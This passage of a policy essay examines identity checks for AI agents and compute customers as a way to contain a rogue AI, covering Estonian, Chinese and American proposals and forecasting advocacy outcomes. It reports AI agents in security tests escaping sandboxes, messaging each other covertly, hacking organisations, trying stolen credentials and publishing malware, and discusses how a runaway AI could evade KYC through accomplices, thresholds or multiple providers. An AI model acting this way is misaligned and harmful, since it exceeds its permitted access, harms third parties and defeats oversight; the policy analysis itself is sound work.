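By October the draft was narrower. Only individuals could register agents, one each at first, and the code would link each agent to its owner in a shared register. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft contradictory and possibly dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said a registered agent would also need a secure way to prove its identity and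 sign documents, comparable to an Estonian ID card. Otherwise a weakly protected agent with broad powers could lower security for everyone. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline.

ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that the country's data protection regulator had a related doubt about what a register entry could prove. An entry might show that a woman had registered an agent, but not that the agent had sent a particular message or that she had asked it to. The spending-limit study gives that doubt some experimental support.

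*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on November 12. Under the bill, registering a code would be voluntary. Registration also reveals less in Estonia than it would in America, because the Estonian state already gives every resident a personal identification code. An American version would first need to link people to the state's records, or get that link from banks. Argentina is instead drafting a law to register businesses made up of AI agents, without giving each agent an ID, according to CPO Magazine.

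Cossa's proposal is the least threatening to the public. The headline of PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) overstates both his position and the scope of his remarks. At a Defense Intelligence Agency conference, he discussed agents that handle the government's own data and said that agencies had no shared way to identify them. His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn. An agency can reasonably insist on knowing which programs are reading its files, and this reveals nothing about private citizens. However, companies that sell to the government may later offer the same technology to everyone else.

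### Privacy groups and the agents themselves

Groups that have fought identity requirements together also disagree about agents. On March 31, 2026, Fight for the Future (2026) published a working paper that treats agents as a threat to privacy in their own right. The group argues that agents need huge amounts of personal data, attract hackers because they have access to so much, and may sacrifice a user's privacy to finish a task. Lia Holland, one of the group's directors, warned that an agent on one person's phone could expose their encrypted chats with everyone they write to. She advised anyone in contact with a likely target of government surveillance to avoid the technology "like the plague".

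The group's announcement doesn't mention wallets or payments. The group is concerned about what agents reveal about people, so it has no obvious reason to welcome a register that would let the government see who uses agents. But it also complains that agents can be hijacked or act against their owners' wishes, which is one of the best arguments for holding someone responsible for them.

EFF's case for anonymous crawlers applies less well to agents that make purchases. A reporter may need to hide who runs a crawler, but a railway about to accept $80 from an agent has good reason to ask who sent it.

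Coin Center has argued that smart contracts have no name or address to record. It could say the same of agents, although an agent usually has an owner with both. Coin Center's donors would gain if agents paid in stablecoins, and the DeFi Education Fund has a similar interest in software that can trade without an account. Fight for the Future joined the cryptocurrency groups in opposing the 2020 wallet rule, but it might not want the same concessions on agents as they do. Strict limits on the data that agent companies collect would address much of Fight for the Future's complaint but do little for Coin Center's donors, who would gain more from an exemption for self-hosted agent wallets.

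## Whether identity checks would stop a rogue AI, and designs that protect privacy

An agent ID helps investigators find an agent's owner, but a runaway AI would have no owner who still controlled it. Identity checks would mainly help by keeping the AI from getting computing power and money, since a program with no legal identity can't lease a data centre or open a bank account in its own name.

### The case for identifying compute customers

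Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed KYC checks for people who rent large amounts of compute. They were mainly worried about the Chinese military and about developers training dangerous models. In a footnote, they also considered an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself, and said that anyone who gets access should be a legitimate legal entity.

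Under their scheme, a provider might collect a company's registration papers, its owners' names and home addresses, and a general description of the project. It would measure how much computing each customer used, as it already does for billing, and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. The provider would not have to look at anyone's code or data.

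Much of the appeal of identity checks is the power to cut off a customer. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a government can't recall a chip it has let a company export, but a provider can restrict or end a rental at any stage. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make KYC part of a worldwide "pause button" for very large training runs. Providers would log each verified customer's use of compute, refuse large amounts to anyone unverified and report suspicious requests, while regulators would audit the records. One author is from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

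Identity checks could help even if they were imperfect. Suppose each copy of a runaway AI can try to open two new cloud accounts before someone finds it and shuts it down. If every attempt succeeds, 100 copies become 200, then 400. If identity checks block 60 percent of the attempts, each copy produces an average of 0.8 new ones, so 100 copies become 80, then 64, and eventually none remain.

A verified name also helps after a provider finds a rogue account. Investigators can ask banks and other providers about the same customer, and they can question that person, who, unlike the AI, can be imprisoned. Without such records, they may depend on luck. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

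### What a threshold misses

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which they put at $50 million. This would exempt almost everyone from identity checks. They expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so it would rarely be unclear whether the checks applied. But an AI that only ran copies of itself would also be far below the threshold, because running a model takes much less compute than training one. Their proposal doesn't cover running models, so it would probably miss the worm-like AI they mention in a footnote.

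The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticises this limit for ignoring the compute used to run models. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a server with eight of them, running at full speed, would take about 40 years to reach the limit.

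A threshold could instead be based on how many chips someone rents at once. The American export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), roughly 760 H100s. An eight-chip server, enough to run many capable models, has a TPP of about 126,000, or 1 percent of that threshold. The table shows what would happen if a government used the same threshold, or a lower one, to decide which customers a cloud provider must identify.

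| Line above which customers identify themselves | Approximate number of H100s | Largest rental from one provider that escapes | Who would have to identify themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 94 eight-chip servers | Large AI developers and a few other big users |
| 1,200,000 TPP | 76 | 9 eight-chip servers | Also AI start-ups and large university groups |
| 120,000 TPP | 7.6 | 7 chips | Also small firms, researchers and hobbyists who rent one server |
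| No minimum | None | None | Everyone who rents a computer |

Under the highest threshold, a rogue AI could rent 94 servers from each cloud company without identifying itself. Only the two lowest thresholds would cover a customer renting a single server, and they would also cover people with no connection to advanced AI. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with light checks on all cloud customers and detailed checks on the largest. The light checks would do more to stop a rogue AI from spreading, but they are also the part of the proposal that resembles the Commerce Department's contested 2024 draft rule.

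A government could limit the loss of privacy by requiring identity checks only for people who rent AI chips, not for those who rent ordinary servers. A newspaper could then store its documents on a server without identifying itself, but a student who rented one AI chip for an afternoon could not stay anonymous.

That compromise works only while dangerous AI needs specialised chips. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a model with only four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when given more computing time per question. Ansari likewise warns that capabilities that once required a data centre can now run on consumer hardware, where there is no provider to ask for identification. The most capable models are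 still much too large for a home computer, so checks on AI chips would be most effective against the strongest systems, at least for a while.

Many customers pay an AI company for each request to its model instead of renting chips. Ansari points out that KYC for these customers would have to cover huge numbers of small, often automated requests rather than a few long contracts. But every request passes through the AI company and belongs to an account, so *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing agents through the company's records. Even malicious operators use such services to get the best models. A suspected Chinese state group, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets.

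The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, and it wouldn't cover an AI that had escaped with a copy of itself. If a rogue AI still depended on its developer's servers, the developer could stop answering its requests. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that investigators eventually traced a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to OpenAI's agents. They warn that an AI hiding on poorly monitored computers would be harder to trace.

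### Helpers, stolen names and stolen machines

Identity checks stop an AI that applies honestly or gives unconvincing false details. They are much weaker against an AI that has a stolen identity or a person willing to open accounts for it, and they don't apply to computers it has broken into. ACAMS, an association for specialists in financial crime, reports that investigators warned in 2025 about the use of AI to get around KYC checks.

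Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one provider can also divide the work among several others. He considers KYC technically straightforward for a single company but difficult to coordinate across many. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers. They suggest a cryptographic technique that lets two companies see only the entries their lists have in common, but they note that competition law may restrict the sharing.

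These weaknesses affect what share of attempts identity checks must defeat to contain an outbreak. If failed attempts take little effort and carry little risk, a copy of the AI might try ten times instead of twice. Checks that defeated 60 percent of its attempts would then leave each copy with four successors, and the outbreak would grow. To shrink it, the checks would have to defeat more than 90 percent. The safety case therefore depends on how much time, effort and risk each attempt involves. Typing a name and a made-up address takes almost no effort, while recruiting a real person takes time and creates a witness.

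### How well identity checks work in banking

Two papers on money laundering controls cast doubt on the claim by Al Ramiah and colleagues that KYC for compute is "a natural extension of its success in finance". Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Judge and Kashyap (2024) write in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the system "seems far from effective", but add that its effects are hard to measure.

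The costs of anti-money-laundering rules are clearer than the benefits. According to RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, businesses spent an estimated $200 billion or more on compliance in 2023. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports a United Nations estimate that criminals launder $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive* cites Europol data suggesting that authorities confiscate about 1 percent of criminal proceeds. It also cites industry surveys in which up to 95 percent of alerts from banks' monitoring systems were false alarms. All these figures are rough, partly because successful launderers hide their work.

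Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 to show how seriously governments can enforce KYC, but the case is also evidence of how badly KYC can fail. The Regulatory Review says that the bank left $18.3 trillion in transactions unmonitored over ten years and helped criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars, while its compliance programme looked adequate on paper. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) says that virtually every large American and West European bank has paid a fine for laundering violations.

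Defenders of the system reasonably point out that banks' reports help the police. Nazzari and Reuter accept this. According to the blog's summary of their work, American suspicious activity reports often add details or corroboration to investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers. Nobody knows how much more laundering there would be without the rules. Governments have also applied them half-heartedly, and the United States has left out lawyers and estate agents, so a stricter system might have done better. The research covers the whole anti-laundering system, so it can't show how much the identity checks achieve by themselves.

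Identity checks on compute customers would probably help investigators, as they do in finance. A provider that discovered a rogue account could give the police a name, an address and a payment history. The checks' poor record at prevention is more worrying, because a government can tolerate a system that misses most laundered money, but a runaway AI that kept most of its computers could replace the ones it lost.

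False alarms would be a problem here too. Suppose a runaway AI holds 100 of the million accounts that rent compute. A test that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest would flag about 10,000 innocent customers, who would make up about 99 percent of everyone flagged. A provider afraid of penalties might close their accounts anyway.

Good compliance would also take time. Egan and Heim write that American regulators barely enforced the bank reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to evade it. A KYC system begun after an outbreak would probably arrive too late for the first months, which is the best argument for preparing one in advance.

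### Proving that a person exists without naming her

To turn away an AI with no human behind it, a cloud provider only needs to know that a real person answers for the account. A privacy-preserving credential can show this without revealing the customer's name. For example, a bank or public office checks a customer's identity once and gives her a signed digital credential. When she rents a server, her phone uses the credential to make a zero-knowledge proof, the same kind of proof that Tornado Cash users made about their deposits. The provider can confirm that a trusted issuer has checked her identity, but it has no name or passport that could leak.

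A cloud provider that accepts an anonymous credential can't tell the police who the customer is. If she sold the use of her credential to a runaway AI, she would be hard to find, and she could sell it many times. Designers can limit the reselling by making her phone produce one fixed code for each provider, which would let the provider recognise her when she returned and cap the number of servers she rented. Because each provider would see a different code, companies couldn't track her by pooling their records, but they also couldn't notice that she had rented the maximum from each of them.

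Hadfield and colleagues describe a design in which each AI agent would carry an identifier that works like a car's number plate. It would mean nothing to most people, but a registry would link it to a responsible person. The design came from an August 2026 workshop of twenty-five people from universities, AI companies and regulators. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process after the agent had caused harm. Businesses could usually ignore the identifier, but Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents might have to disclose more information before renting AI chips or opening a bank account.

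In an outbreak, a provider can immediately suspend an account that is attacking other computers without knowing who owns it, and a court can decide later whether investigators may learn who opened it. Waiting for a court order does more damage when the police want to find that person's other accounts, but emergency judges could handle such requests quickly, and a log of their orders would show how often officials asked.

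Hadfield and colleagues are sceptical of extending KYC across the economy, calling this onerous and hard to apply effectively. They would prefer AI companies to train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it. That would restrain ordinary agents, but a runaway AI might no longer behave as it was trained to.

### A split-knowledge scheme, step by step

In a split-knowledge scheme, one organisation knows who a person is and another knows which agent is hers, so neither alone can identify the person behind the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national version in China that its builders planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the paper's authors are from the organisations that built the system. The process would work as follows if a shopkeeper's agent wanted to rent a server from a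 company that required the credential.

1. The shopkeeper opens an app from the State Information Center, a public body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies her identity, partly by scanning her face.
2. The ministry tells the Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, but not her name. The ministry would give any other organisation a different number for her.
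3. Her agent creates a private key and a matching public key. The Center records the public key beside her reference number and issues a credential for the agent. The credential contains neither her name nor the number.
4. The agent asks to rent the server and uses the credential to make a fresh proof. The cloud company learns that a verified person stands behind the agent and keeps a record of the proof.
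5. If the agent later attacks a hospital, an authority with legal power to investigate takes the record to the Center, which must hand over the reference number.
6. The authority takes that number to the ministry, which must supply the shopkeeper's name.

A hacker who broke into the cloud company would find no names. One who stole the Center's files would get a list of agents and reference numbers, and one who stole the ministry's would get names not linked to any agents. In an ordinary KYC system, however, a single stolen file can connect customers with what they did.

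The scheme can also cut off an agent without naming anyone. If the Center revokes the credential, the agent fails the next time it has to make a proof. According to He and colleagues, the Center can do this to all of one person's agents at once. That would be valuable in an outbreak, but they acknowledge that it amounts to a kill switch. Only authorised government agencies may request it, and He and colleagues have not settled which ones qualify or how the owner could appeal.

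A runaway AI could still defeat the scheme with one paid accomplice, because a person whose face has been scanned once can link any number of agents, which might include thousands of copies of the AI. Agents started by another agent can also share its key, and then no one can tell from the signature which of them acted. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems, so the police might trace an attack to someone who had only sold her credential.

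The main privacy weakness is that both halves belong to one state. No technical barrier stops the authorities from compelling both bodies to identify someone without good reason, and neither body notifies that person. Each body can log only its own step, so no auditor can currently reconstruct a complete search, and a court or parliament would struggle to find out whether officials were abusing the system.

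Cryptography could make abuse harder. A designer might encrypt the link between an agent and its owner and split the key among five holders, such as a court, a privacy regulator, an ombudsman, a university and a civil-liberties group, so that any three had to cooperate to open it. Officials who controlled only two of the holders could learn nothing, whatever order they issued. He and his colleagues concede that this design resists abuse better than theirs, but object that it is difficult to run for a whole country, that a lawful search would fail if too few key-holders were available, and that the state would probably appoint the key-holders anyway.

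### Exclusion, issuers and control

A refugee without papers would fail the first check in any of these designs, even if the later steps protected her privacy well. Foreign customers could have similar trouble, because He and colleagues say that an agent identity issued in China would not automatically be valid in Europe. Whole countries could also be excluded, as happens in banking, where the Global Anticorruption Blog reports that institutions often cut ties with entire poor countries to reduce their risk. Egan and Heim list internet addresses in a "country of concern" and unclear funding as possible signs of a high-risk customer, but these could describe a dissident group as easily as a front company.

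People who do get a credential depend on the issuer. A business could lose access to its servers and its money on the same day if the issuer has a technical failure, raises its prices or revokes the credential by mistake. Competing issuers would reduce that risk, but a rogue AI would look for the most careless one.

Governments would also be tempted to use the system for more than outbreaks. He and colleagues warn that authorities might begin with serious crime and move on to minor offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. China's scheme is voluntary under present law, but they acknowledge that pressure to join grows with every service that demands a credential. They recommend independent oversight, expiry dates and published statistics, but the technology cannot guarantee any of these. American experience with the PATRIOT Act suggests that expiry dates alone would not be enough.

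Compulsory IDs would also remove a form of privacy that agents could provide. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a reader who sends an agent to buy a book on a stigmatised subject. The agent can pay with a single-use card and have the book sent to a locker, so the shop never learns who wanted it and can't set the price by her neighbourhood or presumed race. They admit that this anonymity also makes discrimination harder to prove, and that the people who most need the protection may be least able to afford it. Still, they want the law to deal with abuse without forcing identification. A scheme like China's would hide the reader's name, but her agent would carry the same public identifier to every shop, which would allow the same profiling as an A-corp's credentials.

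The harshest critique is that agent IDs would give states a means of mass control. If issuers also had to certify that each agent was safe, they might inspect its instructions and memory, which could reveal its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A government could limit this danger by requiring IDs only for agents that work for companies and public bodies. That would protect most people's private lives, but a runaway AI could avoid the requirement by posing as somebody's personal assistant.

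He and colleagues expect critics to call their system "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They answer that using it is voluntary and that businesses never learn the owner's name. But they accept that every protection against the state depends on the state's own institutions, and they say such a design is defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities who can unmask people. They decline to say whether China meets that condition.

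## What the groups would probably say and win after a rogue AI outbreak

No government has yet had to choose among these designs in an emergency. The closest precedent came between July and September 2026, when four American AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The developers could switch off the computers running the models, so this was not a rogue AI outbreak. But Congress and the advocacy groups had their first occasion to say what should happen when an AI system attacks third parties without being told to.

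### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed the most serious case, which it calls a "warning shot", on July 21. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had set its agents hacking exercises and tried to keep them off the internet. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software store, then used a flaw in the store to get online. From July 10 they attacked Hugging Face, looking for material that would help with the exercises. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. One agent also took over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity on July 19.

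Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organisations, and the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5. Its spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside testing firm that Anthropic had also used (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the same kind of error in September. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers during an Irregular test in May.

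Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it took that back, concluding that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

One of these incidents involved something like an identity check. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious program on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and the email provider required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number and tried other people's credentials for online payment companies, but got no money. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a number and that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the program before PyPI removed it about an hour later.

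Both sides of the identity dispute can cite this evidence. The phone-number requirement stopped the model on one route and the lack of money stopped it again, which is roughly what supporters of KYC checks expect. But the model got around both obstacles through a single provider that asked no questions. The models broke in using exposed credentials, weak passwords and software flaws, and identity checks on people who rent computers would have prevented none of that.

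### What the groups said, and what EFF had already said

The main public-interest response to the Hugging Face attack was Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (July 31, 2026). It asked Congress to investigate the attack and consider binding safety standards for AI developers. More than forty organisations signed, including Public Knowledge and Common Cause. EFF, CDT, the ACLU, Fight for the Future and Coin Center did not sign. The letter blames decisions OpenAI made about its own tests and does not propose that companies identify their customers.

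Neither EFF nor CDT appears to have commented publicly on the incidents. That is not very surprising, because nobody had responded to the incidents with a proposal that threatened privacy, and EFF had already set out its position in its June testimony to the House subcommittee, seven weeks before the first disclosure.

Guariglia argued there that AI tools have made it much easier to find flaws in software, so secret flaws will not stay secret for long. He wanted the government to disclose every flaw its agencies discover and help fix it, instead of keeping some for spying as it does now. He also wanted public money to shorten the "patch gap", the time between the release of a fix and its installation, and to pay for rewriting critical systems in programming languages that prevent a class of error responsible for at least 65 percent of vulnerabilities. He asked Congress to reform section 702,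 the law under which the National Security Agency makes companies hand over communications. He opposed any rule that would make developers ask permission before releasing a model, calling such limits "neither appropriate nor necessary".

Much of EFF's advice suits the incidents that followed. Claude mostly got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, which ordinary security work would have fixed. The advice is less useful against OpenAI's agents, which found new flaws faster than anyone could have patched them. It doesn't help against an AI system that pays for a server with stolen money and doesn't break into anything. After an outbreak, officials would ask EFF how they could cut off such a system without identity requirements.

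EFF also distrusts the officials who would use any new powers. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. An identity register run by those officials would face the same objection, whatever its technical design.

### The federal bills

Washington's response in 2026 focused on developers. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's safeguards, its monitoring and its containment of models under test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit working on catastrophic AI risks, describes a White House framework under which companies may voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), but none had reached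 the House floor.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, pay for independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The article mentions no requirement to identify people who rent compute or make payments.

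A less prominent draft, released by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on June 29, comes closer to an identity requirement. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) says it is largely meant to protect competition and consumer choice. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that it would have the federal standards agency find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity, its "registration status" and its actions. An identity system for agents could therefore enter American law as a consumer measure, and already be in place if the government wanted to make it compulsory after an outbreak.

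### What separated wins from losses

| Measure | Result | What decided it | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Know Your Customer" rule for banks, 1998 | Regulators withdrew it | Mass protest and a hostile Senate | Identification returned in 2001, explicit monitoring duties in 2016 |
| Section 326 bank identification, 2001 | Congress enacted it | The September 11 attacks | Yes, for 25 years |
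| Records and reports on transfers to self-hosted wallets, 2020 | Treasury withdrew it in 2024 | A missed deadline and a change of president | So far |
| European rules on the same transfers, 2023 | Lawmakers kept the records and dropped automatic reports | Two years of bargaining | Yes, since 2024 |
| Tax reports on cryptocurrency payments above $10,000, 2021 | Congress enacted them, but the IRS suspended them | A lack of detailed regulations | Unsettled |
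| Sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash, 2022 | An appeals court ruled against them and the Treasury lifted them | The wording of a 1977 law | So far, though Congress could amend the law |
| Reports on mixing, 2023 | FinCEN dropped them | The burden on firms and the lawful uses of privacy tools | So far, though the legal power remains |
| Identification of foreign cloud customers, 2024 | Commerce never finished the rule | A change of president and an unresolved legal conflict | Partly, since export rules now require some checks |
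| Texas age checks for pornography sites | The Supreme Court upheld them in 2025 | The state's power to protect minors | Yes |
| Texas age checks in app stores | A judge blocked them in 2025 | The right to use ordinary apps | Texas has appealed |
| Checks on remote users of exported chips, 2026 | Commerce imposed them | No advance comment period, and worry about China | In force |

How long opponents had to respond explains more of the outcomes in this table than any legal argument. The four American rules that failed, in 1999 and the 2020s, were all drafts that an agency had published for comment. Opponents had weeks or months to find flaws, and a change of president ended at least two of the drafts before the agency had dealt with the objections. They had little chance to slow section 326, which Congress passed in a few weeks, or the chip rules, which Commerce issued without asking for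 comment first.

Practical objections also did better than principled ones. FinCEN could not explain how an exchange would learn a stranger's home address, and Commerce could not explain how a web host would tell whether a customer was American. These problems troubled officials who were unmoved by arguments for anonymity. Only one success in the table rests on a constitutional right, the ruling against the Texas app-store law, and it is preliminary.

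Companies that would have borne the cost opposed all four failed American drafts. The civil-liberties groups have never defeated a federal identity requirement that the affected industry was willing to accept, though nobody has really tested whether they could.

Three of the measures followed a shock. The order behind the cloud rule came after Russian-linked hackers entered government networks, and FinCEN proposed its mixing reports less than two weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Both the rule and the proposal failed. Section 326, which followed the September 11 attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, is still law. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the number of deaths at home affects a measure's survival much more than alarm in the press does.

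### A forecast for five measures

The probabilities below are the author's judgement, based on the record in the table and the politics of late 2026, not on a statistical model. Each is the chance that the United States adopts the measure within a year of an outbreak becoming public. A statute, a final rule or a binding emergency order counts as adoption, even if companies do not have to comply until later.

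The probabilities depend on how bad the outbreak is. In the "nuisance" case, copies of an AI system steal money and knock out services for several weeks, causing billions of dollars in damage but almost no deaths. In the "deaths" case, hundreds or thousands of Americans die, perhaps because the system disables hospitals or a power grid, and the public has no doubt about the cause.

| Measure | Civil-liberties groups | Cryptocurrency advocates | Nuisance | Deaths | Precedent |
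|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC for very large compute rentals | CDT bargains over the details; EFF objects but has other priorities | Mostly indifferent | 40% | 80% | Chip rule of November 2026 |
| Identification for every compute rental | Strongly opposed | Opposed, especially if it ends anonymous payment for servers | 7% | 35% | Section 326; the 2024 cloud draft |
| Automatic reports on compute customers to the government | Strongly opposed; they demand court orders | Opposed, but not leading the fight | 20% | 55% | Banks' suspicious activity reports |
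| A verified owner for each agent wallet | Divided | Accept it for wallets that companies provide, oppose it for self-hosted ones | 15% | 50% | Customer identification by stablecoin issuers |
| A ban on self-hosted agent wallets | Opposed | Their first priority to defeat | 3% | 15% | None in American law |

Large rentals are the most likely target because the government already requires data-centre operators overseas to find out who owns their bigger customers. The same approach could be applied to American sites, though this would need new legal authority. The biggest cloud companies already know who most of these customers are. A rule for every rental would also burden web hosts, small firms and students, and it would face the problems that Commerce failed to solve in 2024. After many deaths, legislators might compromise by requiring identification from everyone who rents AI chips. This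 compromise would not count towards the second row, which is one reason the figure there is only 35 percent.

Congress would have to change the law to allow automatic reporting, which the Stored Communications Act now prevents, but a frightened Congress could do that quickly. If the outbreak were only a nuisance, congressional committees would hold hearings, and CDT would argue there that a subpoena is enough.

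The figure for agent wallets assumes that companies such as Circle and Cloudflare would have to verify the owners of wallets they provide. If the rule also covered self-hosted wallets, the government could enforce that part only through exchanges, stablecoin issuers and sellers. A ban on self-hosted wallets would have the same weakness, and President Trump's 2025 order protecting self-custody makes a ban even less likely while he is in office. His administration has been much more willing to control who uses chips.

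In the nuisance case, the groups would probably say what they said in 2020 and 2024. EFF would call the rules a search of millions of innocent people, point to the latest data breach, and ask why the government wasn't making AI companies secure their models. Fight for the Future would organise a mass comment campaign. CDT would file a long legal analysis and propose a narrower alternative. Coin Center would argue that holding a key is not a financial service and that publishing wallet software is speech. Trade associations would object to the cost and ask for a higher threshold. The process would take months, and some of the measures would fail, as the earlier drafts did.

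If an outbreak killed many people, the same groups would have to choose what to fight. The ACLU spent the autumn of 2001 on detention, wiretaps and secret searches. In an outbreak it might face military control of data centres, warrantless searches of private computers and orders to shut down parts of the internet. Requiring identification to rent servers would seem mild by comparison. The groups would object to it, but most of their lawyers would be working on these other issues, and the identity provisions could become law with little opposition.

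### The concessions they could get

If the government adopted any of the five measures, the most likely concession would be a size threshold, with a probability of about 80 percent. Companies also want thresholds, which make a rule much easier to administer. But thresholds would undermine the measures more than any other concession, because a runaway AI could stay below a high threshold at every provider. Officials who understood this would push for a lower one.

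The GUARD Act, the bill on chatbots and children, is a recent example of legislators narrowing who a bill covers but keeping its identity check. EFF had complained that the bill's definitions could cover search engines, and Congress narrowed them. *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), an EFF article that appears on Techdirt, welcomes the change. But the identity check stayed in the bill, although millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. EFF also thought that requiring companies to verify users again from time to time would undermine the bill's language on minimising data, because companies would either keep the documents or keep asking for them.

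The groups would have perhaps a 45 percent chance of winning an expiry date, and a higher one if Congress passed the law in a panic. The sponsors would be giving up little, since most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers became permanent. The groups would do better to ask for published figures as well, showing how often the records had helped to find a rogue system, so that Congress would have evidence of whether the law worked when deciding whether to renew it.

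The groups also have about a 45 percent chance of winning a court-order requirement for records that providers keep, because officials already obtain many customer records that way. A requirement that judges also approve automatic reports is far less likely, since the main reason for such reports is to avoid judges. The most likely compromise is an emergency exception, with a court reviewing each use afterwards.

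Privacy-preserving credentials have the weakest prospects of the four, with perhaps a 15 percent chance that providers could accept them in place of a name within the first year. The technology exists, but no American agency has experience supervising it, and the police would object to losing customers' names. The chance would be much higher if banks or states had begun issuing such credentials before the outbreak.

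### Where the two camps would split

The alliance would probably hold together on compute rules, if only because cryptocurrency advocates have little to trade there, but it would split over wallets. Suppose Congress offered to leave self-hosted wallets alone if exchanges reported every payment they made to an AI agent. Coin Center might refuse, since it considers even reports on cash unconstitutional. But in 2021 it suggested a less intrusive report that FinCEN could adopt if the agency insisted on one, and many of Coin Center's donors could accept the deal. EFF could not accept it because the reports would expose whoever the agents were working for.

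The opposite bargain would also cause trouble. Congress could let people use agents without registering, but let agents hold money only through a supervised company, with strict limits on the data the company kept. That might address many of the concerns Fight for the Future has raised about agents, but it would deprive cryptocurrency firms of a market they are spending heavily to create.

The GUARD Act exposed divisions among the civil-liberties groups. EFF credited the sponsors with narrowing their definitions. Fight for the Future (2026) had called the bill a "Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks" on the eve of the committee's session, and treated any mandate to check ID online as the end of anonymity on the internet. A government that wanted to split the groups after an outbreak would negotiate with CDT, make a few improvements EFF had asked for, and describe everyone still opposed as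 unreasonable.

### Whether the mixer ruling would help

Cryptocurrency advocates would certainly cite the Tornado Cash decision, in which the Fifth Circuit held that the president cannot block software that nobody can own or control. The ruling would not help them much, even though a runaway AI sounds like that kind of software. All but the last of the five measures regulate companies and the people who deal with them, and the court never questioned the government's power to do that.

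An escaped model may also have an owner. Its developer probably still has rights in the copies, much as a theft victim still owns a stolen car, and each copy runs on a machine that belongs to somebody. The court's reasoning depended on contracts that nobody could alter or shut down, whereas a server's owner can shut down the copy running on it.

The decision would help the groups more against a ban on self-hosted agent wallets, if the Treasury tried to impose one by putting wallet software on its sanctions list. The 1977 law also requires a foreign interest in the property, and a model that escaped from a laboratory in California is not obviously foreign. Both arguments would be good ones in court until Congress amended the law, which might take only a week if the outbreak had killed many people.

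### The best argument against the forecast

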